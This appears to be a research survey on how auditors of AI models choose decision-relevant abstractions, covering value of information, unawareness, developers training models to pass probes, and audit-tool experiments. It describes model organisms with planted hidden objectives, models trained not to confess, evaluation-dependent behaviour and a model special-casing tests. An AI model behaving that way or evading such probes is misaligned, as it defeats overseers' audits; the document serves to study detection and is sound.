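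The information bottleneck also can't distinguish a cause from a mere predictor. In the earlier example of images with bars, a vertical bar predicts the viewer's response but doesn't affect it. If the four kinds of image are equally common, recording only the vertical bar gives 0.12 bits of information about the response, and recording only the horizontal bar gives 0.07. The method would keep the vertical bar if it could keep only one. But when someone paints the bars in, the vertical bar gives 0 bits and the horizontal bar still gives 0.07.

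*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) replaces the second term of the information bottleneck with the information that setting T gives about Y. In its running example, laboratory strains of mice are heavier than wild-derived ones, so a mutation that is common in wild-derived mice is associated with low body mass even if it has no effect on it. The causal version discards such a mutation if the analyst knows the effects of interventions or can calculate them from observations, for instance by adjusting for strain.

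"Setting T" needs a definition because T is a group, and the experimenter can set only its members. Simoes and colleagues average the members' effects using weights the analyst chooses, and in practice they weight every intervention equally. This average depends on the weights and can hide opposite effects within a group, as with the two diets that raise total cholesterol. An auditor should therefore also check whether the members of each group have similar effects.

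### How people compress causal models

People also have to choose how much detail to keep when they read or summarise findings. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose that people prefer simpler causal models as long as the missing detail has no value for their decisions. Simplifying can mean coarsening a variable or dropping one. The value of the lost information is

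VOI(detailed variables) − VOI(simplified variables),

where VOI is the value of information. Kinney and Lombrozo show that, for an agent whose only aim is to predict an effect, the value lost equals the bits lost. This holds if the agent's reward for assigning probability a(e) to the effect that occurs is log₂[a(e) / p(e)], where p(e) is its ordinary probability. For agents with other aims, the two can differ.

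Six experiments with about 2,400 people in total tested the theory. In the first, 450 people read invented reports, for instance about an insect that often developed blue wings when its larvae grew in a warm tank. The share with blue wings was 70% in warm, dry tanks and 70%, 85% or 98% in warm, humid ones, depending on the version. Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary.

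When humidity made no difference, people on average preferred "a warm tank causes blue wings" to "a warm, humid tank causes blue wings". At 85% there was no significant difference, and at 98% they preferred the detailed claim. The share who strictly preferred the simple claim fell from 36% to 21% and then 10%. In the second experiment, 483 people rated the simple claim before the detailed ones, and the share who strictly preferred the simple claim fell from 39% to 2% as it lost more information. The preference for simplicity was modest, since most people didn't strictly prefer the simple claim even when the extra detail was useless.

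The third experiment, with 458 people, tested whether people instead prefer the cause that makes the largest difference to the probability of the effect. Their preferences stayed the same when that difference changed but the amount of information lost did not.

The fourth experiment varied the decision instead of the facts. A pharmacist had to stock every headache medicine that worked in at least a given share of patients. Type-1 Reptol, an invented ingredient, worked in 85% or 98% of patients, and Type-2 in 70%. At a 50% threshold, the pharmacist would stock both types, and people rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the claim about Type-1. At an 80% threshold, only Type-1 qualified, and people preferred the claim about Type-1. Kinney and Lombrozo analysed 372 participants and excluded 408 who failed comprehension checks, but found similar patterns with everyone included.

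In the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote their own summaries without seeing the data again. When the distinction between the two types didn't matter to the decision, they were more likely to state that the types did not need separate treatment. The amount of information lost had no significant effect on whether they did so. An auditor who wants readers to remember the difference between A and B should therefore name a decision that depends on it.

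In the sixth experiment, 202 people played a game in which they bought a note card about the strength of five remedies. A card saying that mushrooms were stronger than flowers cost 100 coins, and a card ranking all five remedies cost 100 or 120. Most people bought the full ranking when the prices were equal. When the full ranking cost more, many chose the short card, especially if the mushrooms were nearly equal in strength. Another version of the experiment reproduced the effect of price but not the effect of how much information the short card left out.

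The participants, all in the United States, completed online tasks that each took only a few minutes. Kinney and Lombrozo leave open whether scientists make the same trade-off. Their results concern what people prefer and do not establish that such summaries lead to good decisions.

### Refining a variable during an investigation

An auditor doesn't have to fix the level of detail in advance. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for adding detail as an agent learns. The agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. It works with groups of states and actions, which produces two kinds of error. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error bounds what the simplification itself can distort. Rosas proves that

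error in estimated value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent values later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an abstraction error of 0.3 keeps the bound at 3 or more however long the agent learns. Rosas's rule is to start with coarse groups and refine them once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

Rosas tested the rule on small simulated tasks. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original set of state-action pairs remained. The exact method merges only pairs that are equivalent for planning. The adaptive figures are for the first stage at which the agent's choices were optimal.

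| Task | Exact method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between four rooms | 95% | 32% |
| Driving a taxi | 33% | 16% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 20% | 13% |

The exact method preserves the value of every choice, while the adaptive method may distort values that don't affect the best choice. The adaptive method's objective has separate terms for information about states and about actions, which shows where a task can be simplified. In the taxi task, the actions could be compressed most, because picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few situations. Each task had at most about 3,000 state-action pairs. Extending the method to agents that learn from samples is future work, and a language model's internal states would be a much larger problem.

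An auditor could still borrow the rule. The previous section's imperfect probe for "C or D" gives an expected utility of 6.06. A perfect probe for the same distinction would give 7.4, so the probe's errors reduce expected utility by 1.34. Merging C and D reduces it by only 0.3. The auditor should improve the probe first, and start separating C from D when the probe's errors reduce expected utility by about as much as the merger does.

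### What bits leave out

Bits measure the length of a message, but an auditor's work is mostly finding out what the message should be. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the cue takes 1 hour, making inputs look like ordinary use takes 2 hours, and running long tasks takes 40. Removing the cue separates B from the rest, and the other two tests together give the grouping {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Both groupings need 0.88 bits, but the first takes 1 hour of testing and adds 0.6 points, while the second takes 42 hours and adds 3.1.

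Kinney and Lombrozo don't measure compression by entropy, which was used to calculate these figures, because they see no reason why the probability of a variable's values should affect how compressed it is. They call one variable more compressed than another only if it can be produced by merging the other's values. Under entropy, separating D from the rest takes few bits because D is rare, but rare mechanisms may be the hardest to find.

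The bit count also excludes the work of designing the encoder. Genewein and Braun note that the standard algorithm has to evaluate the utility of every combination of action and observation, which can take a lot of computation.

Arumugam and colleagues say openly that their framework assumes a tighter link between beliefs and actions is more costly, and they mention models of limited reasoning that don't rely on information theory. For an audit, the simplest repair is to replace the information term with the actual cost:

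expected utility − price per hour × hours.

With the invented hours above, the pair of tests that finds C and D is the best choice if each hour is weighted at less than about 0.06 points. Between that and 0.6 points, removing the cue alone is best. Above 0.6 points, even that test isn't worthwhile. The same formula works with computing time or money in place of hours. Bits are still a reasonable unit if the main constraint is communication, for instance when a monitor has to summarise millions of conversations for a few human reviewers.

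### Limits on the worst loss

The randomised encoder restricts a model with mechanism D 55% of the time, instead of withholding it. Its average regret under D is 5.5 points, but D has a probability of only 0.05, so this adds less than 0.3 to the overall average. The hard grouping that separates D from the rest has a higher overall loss (2.6 against 0.93), but it always withholds under D and never loses more than 4 points under any mechanism. If the auditor requires average regret of at most 4 points under every mechanism, only the hard grouping meets the requirement of the two.

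A rarer disaster can barely change the average loss. Suppose a fifth mechanism has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and releasing a model that uses it loses 1,000 points. Merging it with A and B adds only 0.1 to the average loss, less than merging C with D. If the probability and the utility are right, 0.1 is the correct figure for an auditor who maximises expected utility. But if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the figure is 1, and few auditors could use test results to tell those two probabilities apart. A limit on the loss under each mechanism doesn't depend on estimating the mechanism's probability.

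Worst-case limits are harder to work with. Rosas's bound uses the largest abstraction error over all states, but his algorithm minimises an average because the worst-case measure often takes a great deal of computation. He also gives conditions under which the average is still informative about the worst case. An auditor with only a few mechanisms can check each one, but the limit covers only those mechanisms. The limit also ignores how likely each mechanism is, so a single far-fetched one can force the auditor to keep a distinction that will almost certainly never matter.

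A limit on the probability of a large loss is less strict. For example, the auditor could require the chance of losing more than 40 points to be below 1 in 10,000. The randomised encoder would pass, since it releases a model with C or D about 6 times in 100,000. It would still restrict more than half of the models with D, but the limit allows this because each of those mistakes loses only 10 points. The auditor therefore has to decide which losses count as disasters before choosing the limit.

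## What a decision-relevant variable can miss

Every merger in the last two sections relied on a decision problem the auditor had written down in advance, with one use of the model, one set of probabilities, one list of mechanisms and one table of utilities. If any of these is wrong, the merged variable may hide the distinction that matters. A variable can also stop working because developers learn that it determines which models pass.

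### When the use changes

Suppose that after the audit the developer lets customers write their own instructions, and the standard phrase disappears from all requests. A model with mechanism B now breaks the safety rule. Releasing it is worth −50 points instead of 8, and restricting it is worth 1 instead of 6. The other utilities and all the probabilities stay the same.

| Auditor | A | B | C | D | Expected utility |
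|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all four apart | release | restrict | restrict | withhold | 5.6 |
| Merged A and B, notices the change | restrict | restrict | restrict | withhold | 3.6 |
| Never investigated, notices the change | restrict | restrict | restrict | restrict | 3.1 |
| Merged A and B, keeps the old rule | release | release | restrict | withhold | −9.7 |

The auditor in the second row has to restrict models with A because they might have B. For the merged pair, release is now worth 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × (−50) = −12.5, against about 4.1 for restriction. This auditor loses 2 points by not distinguishing A from B. An auditor who also fails to notice the change loses another 13.3 and does far worse than someone who never looked inside the model. Most of the combined loss therefore comes from still using a rule after its assumption has failed.

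The warning sign is the share of requests without the phrase, which a developer can count automatically. If the utilities under B change in proportion to this share, an auditor who knew the mechanism was B would switch from release to restriction at about 4%, while an auditor who knew only that it was A or B would not switch until about 16%.

Nobody will count these requests unless they know the requests matter, so the auditor should record every merger and the reason for it. For A and B, the auditor could write that release beat restriction by 4 points under A and 2 under B, provided every request contained the phrase. Anyone who later changes the instructions can then see which finding to re-examine.

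Keeping the raw measurements lets a later auditor split a merged variable without starting again. If the first auditor removed the cue in a test but reported only "A or B", the later auditor can immediately use the stored result to tell A from B. Storing activations takes more space but is feasible. At 2 bytes per number, a layer of 4,000 numbers needs 8 kilobytes for each fragment of text, so 10,000 prompts of 500 fragments each would need 40 gigabytes. However, the archive covers only inputs that somebody ran, and these may all have contained the phrase.

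In that case the auditor has to test the model again. For a model already known to have A or B, removing the cue raises expected utility under the new use from 4.1 to 6.6, and the test took only an hour in the previous section's invented timings. As long as the developer hasn't retrained the model, a re-audit after a change of use therefore has to reopen only the mergers whose recorded reasons no longer hold.

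### When the probabilities are wrong

An auditor may also skip a distinction because it seems unlikely to matter. Suppose the auditor assigns probabilities of 61.25% to A, 36.75% to B, 1.5% to C and 0.5% to D. Release then has an expected utility of about 8.17. A perfect test that separated A and B from C and D would raise this to 9.07 by avoiding expected losses of 0.6 under C and 0.3 under D. The test seems to be worth 0.90, so if running it would reduce utility by 1 point, the auditor skips it and recommends release.

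If the original probabilities of 15% and 5% were right, release is actually worth −1.6. Running the test would have yielded 6.4 (7.4 minus the 1-point deduction for testing), which is 8 points more. The standard tests don't reveal the mistake, because a model with any of the four mechanisms passes them. The value of information isn't an independent check either, because the auditor calculates it from the same probabilities. An auditor who underestimates a danger therefore also underestimates the value of looking for it.

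The table below shows a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for different combined probabilities of C and D. C stays three times as likely as D, and the ratio of A to B does not change.

| Probability of C or D | Best action without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | release | 0.45 |
| 2% | release | 0.90 |
| 5% | release | 2.25 |
| 10% | restrict | 3.03 |
| 20% | restrict | 2.80 |

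The test is worth more than 1 point at any probability between about 2.2% and 89%. The auditor's estimate of 2% lies just outside that range, and a decision that depends on such a small margin in an unmeasured number is a warning sign. Running the test when 2% is right loses 0.10 points, while skipping it when 20% is right loses 8. The auditor should therefore run the test if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the original probabilities are right.

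Sensitivity analysis also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the range of probabilities to try. If the range is wide enough, almost any distinction could matter, and the auditor would again have to keep all of them. In this example the choice is easy, since the test is the better option across nearly the whole range.

### Mechanisms missing from the list

An auditor can't use the value of information to assess a test for a mechanism that isn't on the auditor's list. Every calculation so far has added up results over A, B, C and D, so a fifth mechanism contributes nothing to any of them. Suppose a model obeys the safety rule except when a request is in a particular language. It would obey in all four test conditions of the first section, and the auditor would classify it as A, which in practice means that the model has passed every test the auditor thought of.

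Decision theorists call this problem unawareness. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and distinguishes it from treating an event as impossible. Unawareness limits sensitivity analysis, because an auditor can raise D's probability from zero and see what changes only if they have thought of D.

Standard models of knowledge, which start from a fixed list of states, can't represent unawareness in a useful way. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) describes a 1998 theorem by Dekel and colleagues that shows this. Depending on what the model assumes about knowledge, an agent is either aware of everything or, if unaware of anything, knows nothing.

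Thinking of a new mechanism can be worth more than testing for it. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of awareness as the gain from considering all the possible states, before learning which one is true. Under his assumptions, if the best attainable result in each state is fixed, the values of awareness and information add up to a constant, so one is larger when the other is smaller.

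The same trade-off appears in the example audit, although his theorem doesn't cover it directly. An auditor aware only of A and B would release the model, for a true expected utility of −1.6. Adding C and D to the list, without running any tests, changes the recommendation to restriction and raises the expected utility to 4.6, a gain of 6.2 points. Learning the exact mechanism then adds only 3.1. Awareness is so valuable here because restriction is a good precaution. If restriction were worth only 3 points under A and B instead of 6, awareness would gain 3.8 points and information 5.5, for the same total of 9.3.

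Information can even do harm when the list is incomplete. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent who has correct probabilities for every event they are aware of. In that model, the agent misunderstands what changes in awareness reveal. The example audit shows a simpler way that information can do harm. Suppose an auditor has listed A, B and C but not D, and makes the input look like ordinary use to test whether the mechanism is C. The auditor expects to gain 2.7 points, because ruling out C seems to make release safe. The true gain is 0.1, because the auditor now also releases models with D. If D had a probability of 6% and A of 49%, the auditor would lose 0.4 points by running the test.

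One reply is to add an entry for whatever the list leaves out. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give the decision-maker an extra consequence called "none of the above", with its own utility. In their example, each of two medications can succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect, which makes nine combinations. The decision-maker can fully describe only four of them. The utility of the unknown consequence is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone who fears it.

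An auditor can similarly add "something else" to the list of mechanisms. Suppose the tests have ruled out C and D, and the auditor values release under "something else" at −100 and restriction at −10. Release is then the best action only if the probability of "something else" is below about 3.5%. Adding the entry makes the auditor more cautious, but it doesn't help in choosing a test, because nobody can predict what results an undescribed mechanism would produce. The probability of "something else" doesn't have to fall when the auditor finds an unexpected mechanism, since the discovery may be a good reason to expect others. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer regions unexplored, whereas discovering the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to learn.

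To find such a mechanism, the auditor needs a method whose possible answers aren't fixed in advance. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders remain promising for discovering unknown concepts, even though they may do worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts the researcher has already specified. This includes cases where an auditor wants to discover what biases a model's outputs.

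A measure of value for a fixed question doesn't count such discoveries. In the audit experiment by Guo and colleagues, the question was whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The three most important features from a sparse autoencoder provided almost all the available information. A feature that exposed some unrelated fault would have scored zero. An auditor should therefore set aside some time for open-ended search, without having to justify each hour in advance. The calculation can't determine how much time, but the search must have a limit, or the auditor would never reach a recommendation.

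Two clusters of activations may look distinct to an auditor even though nobody knows what separates them. *Partial Awareness* (2018) considers an axiom under which a person values two objects equally unless the person can articulate some difference between them. A weaker axiom lets someone value a quantum computer above an ordinary one without knowing how to define it. The weaker axiom suits an audit better because it allows the auditor to treat the clusters as distinct until someone can explain the difference.

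De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that becoming aware of something new means becoming able to make finer distinctions. On this view, the auditor's group A already contained the language-dependent mechanism, and discovering it splits the group. Stored measurements then have a second use, since a later auditor can search them for older models that belong in the new group.

### Whose utilities the auditor uses

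Kinney and Watson build their groups for a single agent, but an audit usually affects several parties. Suppose the developer bears little of the harm under C, the regulator expects customers to remove the phrase one day, and one customer will use the model only for short tasks. Each party then has its own best actions and therefore its own grouping.

| Party | A | B | C | D | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
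| Developer | release | release | release | withhold | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Regulator | release | restrict | restrict | withhold | {A}, {B, C}, {D} |
| Customer with short tasks | buy | buy | avoid | buy | {A, B, D}, {C} |

If the developer sets the utilities, the audit distinguishes only D from the rest. A customer who reads that the mechanism isn't D learns almost nothing about C, the only mechanism that matters to this customer and whose probability rises only from 15% to 15.8%. The report is accurate, and the developer doesn't need to hide anything, because the auditor never distinguished C from the two other mechanisms that remain. A report that gives a verdict without stating the utilities behind it should therefore worry anyone whose interests differ from those of the party that commissioned the report. A variable that served all three parties would have to distinguish all four mechanisms.

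Utilities also affect which instrument looks best. Of the imperfect probes valued earlier, one flags 90% of models with C or D and 10% of the rest, and another flags 98% and 30%. If a model is not flagged, the probability that it has C or D is 2.7% with the first probe and 0.7% with the second. If it is flagged, the probability is 69% with the first and 45% with the second. The table shows whether each probe could change the decision of a party that will accept a release only if this probability is below some limit.

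| Highest acceptable probability of C or D | 90%/10% probe | 98%/30% probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | no | yes |
| 6.9% (the example audit) | yes | yes |
| 50% | yes | no |

The choice of probe determines whose decisions the audit can inform. A cautious regulator with a limit of 2% would reject a model whether or not it passed the first probe, and a developer with a limit of 50% would accept a model whether or not the second probe flagged it.

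Guo and colleagues propose a way to compare signals when the utilities are unclear. For example, they note that doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. For a state with two values, such as "safe" and "dangerous", the analyst calculates what each signal is worth at every possible limit. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every limit, it is worth at least as much whatever the decision-maker's utilities. Neither of the two probes is worth at least as much as the other at every limit.

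They also define a signal's robust value as its lowest value at any limit. For an imperfect probe this is zero, because someone with an extreme enough limit will never change their mind. The auditor can get a more useful answer by asking the actual parties for their limits and checking only that range. Publishing the probe's readings and error rates with the verdict also helps, because each party can then apply its own limit, but it can't restore a distinction that the probe never measured.

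### When developers can aim at the measure

An auditor estimates a probe's error rates on models that nobody has trained to pass it. Once a model must pass the probe before release, its developer has a reason to change whatever signal the probe detects, which may be easier than changing the mechanism. For example, if the probe detects the faint trace of mechanism C described in the first section, training that removed the trace would make the model pass without making it any safer.

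This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a developer makes a small change to each flagged model and submits it again. Each new version keeps the same mechanism, but the 90%/10% probe has another chance to miss it or wrongly flag it. The auditor learns only that the model eventually passed.

| Attempts allowed | Share of models with C or D that pass | Probability of C or D after a pass |
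|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 19% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 34% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 14.0% |

The auditor in the example should release a model only if the probability of C or D is below 6.9%. If the developer may try four times, a pass no longer justifies release. The probe is as accurate on each version as before, but with repeated attempts, the version that passes is more likely to be one the probe gets wrong. If the developer instead trained a new model after every flag, with the original chances of each mechanism, the probability of C or D after a pass would stay at 2.7%. The auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts there were and what changed between them.

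The usual argument that information can't hurt a rational agent also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Skyrms with the result that this guarantee fails in strategic settings, where actions do affect those probabilities. Announcing a rule to release every unflagged model creates such a setting. A developer who relies on the probe might take less care to prevent C and D, and the auditor's 20% would then be too low.

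Research on interpretability may be under similar pressure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post by yogesh, argues that once a safety metric decides which projects continue, researchers improve the metric instead of trying to understand the model. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026, which train Claude to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that the translation could describe structure that isn't in the activations. An audit that passed models based on such text would reward a reassuring translation, whether or not it was true.

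The post is an opinion piece with no experiments, and its example shows an unreliable instrument more clearly than an instrument under pressure. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to the metric. An auditor doesn't have to choose between them, because they can use one measure to make the decision and others to check it.

A measure the developer has never seen is the most direct check. Suppose a model has passed the familiar probe within ten attempts, so that the probability of C or D is 14%. If it also passes an unseen probe with the same error rates, and the two probes' errors are independent, the probability falls to 1.8%. If successive models do better on the familiar probe but no better on the unseen one, the familiar probe has probably stopped tracking the mechanism. The auditor can also prefer variables that interventions have shown to affect the behaviour,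 since a developer can't simply erase those without changing the behaviour. Retraining may still move the same information to another part of the network, so the auditor has to repeat the interventions on each new version. The developer also learns something about the unseen probe from every result the auditor reports, so the probe doesn't stay unseen for long.

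## What experiments with audit tools have found

Researchers measure an audit tool's error rates on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have hidden behaviours. They test whether tools that read a network's internals help someone find the behaviour, predict the model's outputs or support a claim in a report. Some tools helped, but the benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

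### Finding a planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams identified it by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques they used. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes in four are compatible with any true rate from about 19% to 99% (at 95% confidence). Researchers also cannot repeat the exercise with the same people, who now know the answer.

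Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned from conversations that showed it and two from documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using weaker training for one model in each pair and stronger training for the other.

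The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
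| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, so the three best tools needed no access to the audited model's internals. Five other tools did need that access, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On the easiest models (those trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession), these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

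Some tools had large effects on particular behaviours that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the helper tools did slightly better, at 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

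Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Without that false-alarm rate, an auditor can't calculate how useful a tool is. The best tool's average of 58% is also below the roughly 73% that a probe with 10% false alarms needed in the example audit. The benchmark also scores finding flattery the same as finding a secret political loyalty. AuditBench is closer to the decision-relevant approach, since the agent had one fixed question to answer, but it has no utilities.

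### What internal readings add to ten examples

The agent in AuditBench could question a model at length. An internal tool might therefore have improved its results by revealing something that no conversation could, or only by helping the agent ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by giving every auditor the same ten examples and controlling the model's statements about itself.

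The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes-or-no questions according to a hidden rule. Each question described a car, a film or a request to an AI system using ten fields, such as colour and price. The rule was a decision tree that checked one to four of the fields. For requests to an AI system, one field was whether the system was under evaluation or in deployment, so a planted rule could resemble mechanism C. A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully, and a third learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields. The rest were not trained to explain their answers.

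Each auditor consisted of two language models. The first saw ten random questions with the audited model's answers and wrote a rule, which the second used to predict the audited model's answers to 90 other questions. Some auditors also received the audited model's explanations, or the output of one internal tool, for the same ten questions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
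|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how strongly a small change to each word of the question would shift the model's preference between yes and no. Relevance patching refines this idea. These two tools added about 3 to 5 points when the model's explanations were absent or misleading. The other internal tools never added more than half a point. One of them, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. Truthful explanations from the model were more useful than any internal tool.

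A program with no access to internals came close to the best tool. It sampled decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. Its scores were 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, only 0.2 points behind relevance patching when explanations were misleading. The program had an unfair advantage because its designers built in the fact that the rule was a decision tree. Still, a good guess about the form of a mechanism may help an auditor almost as much as examining the internals.

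Relevance patching helped the auditor more with finding the fields that mattered than with predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the auditor's rule named the right fields, penalizing both missed and wrong fields. Without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, the score rose by 22.7 points, but accuracy in predicting answers rose by only 3.6 points, to about 61%. The auditor often identified the right fields but got the thresholds wrong.

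The number of examples also mattered. With three examples instead of ten, and no truthful explanations, relevance patching added just over 10 points. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, try to improve the auditor. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by 1 to 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

### A limit on what a tool can add

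Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the benefit of any internal tool. Let Y be the model's answer to a new question X. The auditor already has the examples, D, and the model's explanation, V. If the tool's output is W, then

gain in best attainable accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term under the root is conditional mutual information, the average amount of information W adds about the answer for someone who already has D, V and X. It uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.69 units.

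The proof starts with an ideal auditor who has D, V and X and gives "yes" a probability of p. This auditor's best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p to q, and the best guess is then right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. The average gain in accuracy is therefore at most the average of |q − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two predictions. The average divergence is the conditional mutual information, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

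A gain of 5 points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) of information per answer. When the explanation is truthful, the tool can add less, because V already contains much of the information W could provide.

More information permits a larger gain but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the answer is yes, and the tool's output changes this to either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. The output carries 0.11 bits, for which the formula allows a gain of up to 19 points, but the actual gain is zero because the auditor guesses "yes" either way.

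### What the readings pick up

To find out why gradients helped and other readings didn't, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave the fields. They used 80 of the car models and the five fields with two possible values. A field's score could vary for three reasons: which field it was, which value it had in that question, and whether the model's rule used it. They added these reasons one at a time and recorded how much more of the variation each explained.

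| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Unusually active autoencoder features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues call the first two sources task representation and the third decision computation. "Decision" means the model's yes or no answer, not the auditor's choice of action. The logit lens scored some fields higher than others regardless of the rule. An auditor using it might learn that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the answer. Gradients do better because they estimate the effect of changing the input, which is close to what an intervention measures.

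Pando is mainly relevant to abstractions meant for any use, because its auditors had to predict outputs across a range of inputs and the experiment included no actions or utilities beyond accuracy. The results support prioritising what changes the output over what is merely present in the network, in line with the causal rule, although nobody in the study built a causal abstraction. The auditors couldn't choose their own questions, but the models were small and each planted rule used clearly labelled fields. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

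### Whether auditors use what they are given

Even a tool that reveals something relevant may not help the person or program using it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. Agents often ignored their tools, and never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools misled them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. A sparse autoencoder displayed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

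In Guo and colleagues' audit experiment, from *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the auditor had to judge which of two small networks, one of them trained on toxic comments, had produced an output. The explanation consisted of up to five sparse autoencoder features. With three features, an ideal reasoner could get all but about 4% of the possible gain.

The actual auditors gained much less. Compared with having no features, their accuracy rose by 0 percentage points with one or two features, 2 with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. The fourth and fifth features added almost no new information but still helped, perhaps because they made the pattern easier to recognise. An auditor who chose the number of features by their theoretical value alone would have stopped at three and missed half of the 4-point gain.

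Guo and colleagues simulated the auditors with a language model, Qwen3-14B, and human auditors might find the same features more or less useful. The experiment also compared only two networks, so features that distinguish the two may reflect an accidental difference instead of the effect of toxic comments. This study is the closest to the decision-relevant approach, because it states the actions, states and utilities in advance. But its utility is accuracy, which treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad.

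Readers of an audit report have to judge whether its evidence supports its claims. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how evidence from a model's internals affects such reports. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, 600 in all, with different supporting evidence each time. The reports stated, for example, who had to do what. Some of the evidence came from the internals of Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage. Five human reviewers wrote reference answers and scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

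| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

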